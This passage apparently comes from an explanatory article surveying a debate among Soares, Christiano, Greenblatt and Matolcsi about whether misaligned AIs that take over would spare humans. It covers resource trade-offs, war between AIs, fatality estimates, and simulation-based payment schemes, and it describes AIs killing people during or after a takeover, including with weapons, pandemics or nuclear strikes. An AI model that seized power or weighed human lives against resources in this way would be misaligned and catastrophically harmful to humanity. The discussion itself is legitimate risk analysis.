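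Soares replied that his post was about fully indifferent AI, and that giving an AI even a tiny amount of lasting care for people would be almost as hard as giving it human values in full. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But a superintelligence might satisfy that preference by building an improved version of humanity, which he would still count as killing everyone. He compares this to people who protect nature but would change it to remove animal suffering or suit their own tastes. Christiano also grants that an AI with a small preference about people could prefer that they die.

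*I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* raises another objection, that an AI that cares slightly about people won't necessarily spend even a slight share of its resources on them. One reader of a later essay imagined an AI that loses 1 point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would lose it as many points as it could gain from 8 million stars, so it would leave the Earth its sunlight. The reader thought it would also slow its expansion to avoid killing people.

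Ord's figure suggests that the AI would not slow down much. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, a year's delay loses the AI 300 trillion points. It would rather not kill people, but it would wait only about 14 minutes to save all of humanity because it values galaxies far more.

An AI would wait longer if it did not add up its goals like this. People often refuse to kill even when killing would do more good overall, and many set aside a share of their income for causes they care about only a little. An AI with similar habits might accept a month's delay. Mohseni calculated the very high levels of care using a model in which the AI, like the one that counts stars, always values more resources for itself. The dispute therefore depends less on how much an AI cares about humans than on whether it weighs that care against everything else it could have.

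Christiano thinks war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason people would die after an AI takeover. If industry doubles every month, an AI that delays its growth by a month to protect people ends up half the size of an otherwise equal rival that does not. An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting, but one with rivals could lose a war, so it might sacrifice people even if it cared about them a fair amount. Soares expects less conflict because he thinks a single AI could quickly become too strong for rivals to challenge.

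### How many people would die?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized nearly all power. On average, he expects about half of all living people to die, and he gives a 25% chance that everyone does.

Like Christiano, he thinks protecting people would take very little. Preserving the Earth's environment would probably use less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters on a ruined planet would use less, and running copies of their minds on computers might use about a trillionth. He puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at 20%, because the AIs might be impatient, race one another or neglect such a minor task. Together these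 figures give about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He raises the chance of survival somewhat because the AIs might care a lot or might not want to expand quickly.

Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5% for deaths during the takeover, when weapons or a pandemic might help the AIs win. This brings the total chance of extinction to about 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die from all these causes, which adds about another quarter of today's population to the expected deaths.

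Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. The numbers are guesses, and they aren't estimates of what an indifferent superintelligence would do. If AIs held all the power, did not care about people and had no outside reason to protect them, he expects everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry. His 25% figure is that low because he doubts that AIs would be so indifferent or so free of outside incentives. One commenter accepted the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would have even a small motive to spare people at no more than 10 to 15%.

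### Payment from elsewhere

An indifferent AI might also spare people because somebody else pays it to. Greenblatt thinks it could eventually meet aliens who care about humans, and Soares accepts that an AI might save people's brain patterns to sell to such buyers. But an AI that cared only about the payment would choose whichever form of preservation took the fewest resources and was still acceptable to the buyer. If the buyer accepted stored brain patterns, the AI could kill everyone and sell the patterns.

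Matolcsi suggests the buyers could be humans in a world where alignment succeeded. They would run many simulations of societies about to build a superintelligence, each realistic enough to fool a young AI. If the simulated AI took over but then altered itself so that it would not harm people for at least a billion years, the humans would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harmed people, or tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before making this change, it would get at most a computer to run on.

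An AI in the real world could not be sure that it was not being tested in this way. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that it is in such a simulation, and that sparing people in the real world would lose it one planet. It gains on average by sparing them if

10q > 1 − q

which is true if q is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it thinks the humans are only 50% likely to keep their word, q has to be above 17%. The AI doesn't have to care about people at all, only about having more planets. If it also loses galaxies through delay, the humans have to offer much more. Matolcsi calculates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach, even if aliens were competing for the same space, and he thinks enough people would be willing to pay for that.

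In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argues against several related hopes, including the idea that a paperclip-making AI would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Soares also raised three objections to payment from more successful worlds, in comments that predate Matolcsi's essay.

He thinks such worlds may be extremely rare. If success would have required 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to turn out differently, such worlds would make up less than one part in 10²² of the total, and their inhabitants could hardly buy a single star for the rest. Matolcsi replies that the payment could come from any civilisation similar to ours, including one whose history diverged 200 years ago. A rare civilisation could also make up for its rarity by running more simulations.

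Soares also doubted that the survivors could guess what each hostile AI wanted, since one might want paperclips and another gold obelisks. This objection is weak against the simulation plan, because the humans running a simulation could observe the AI's goal before deciding what to give it. Finally, he suspected that the survivors would find better uses for their planets. Matolcsi answered that a few individuals could give planets from their own share, and said he intends to. But he worried that he might lose interest once he was safe, and a commenter pointed out that nobody today can bind people who will live after a successful transition.

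A hostile AI that had won could run simulations too, and reward young AIs for ignoring people. If humans had only a 1% chance of winning, the AIs that won in the other 99% of cases would have far more resources for this. Humans would then have to offer much more, or settle for much less than the survival of the Earth. Matolcsi's plan also fails if the AI thinks its simulators probably want something else, or if it refuses to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward.

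The argument is most plausible when sparing people takes very few resources, because even a small chance of a reward might be enough reason to do it. The prospect of a reward would protect people much less during the takeover. Matolcsi proposes reducing the reward for each person killed, but an AI could give up the full reward of ten planets for a slightly better chance of winning the reachable universe. If using nuclear weapons against a country improved that chance, the promised reward would not stop the AI from using them.
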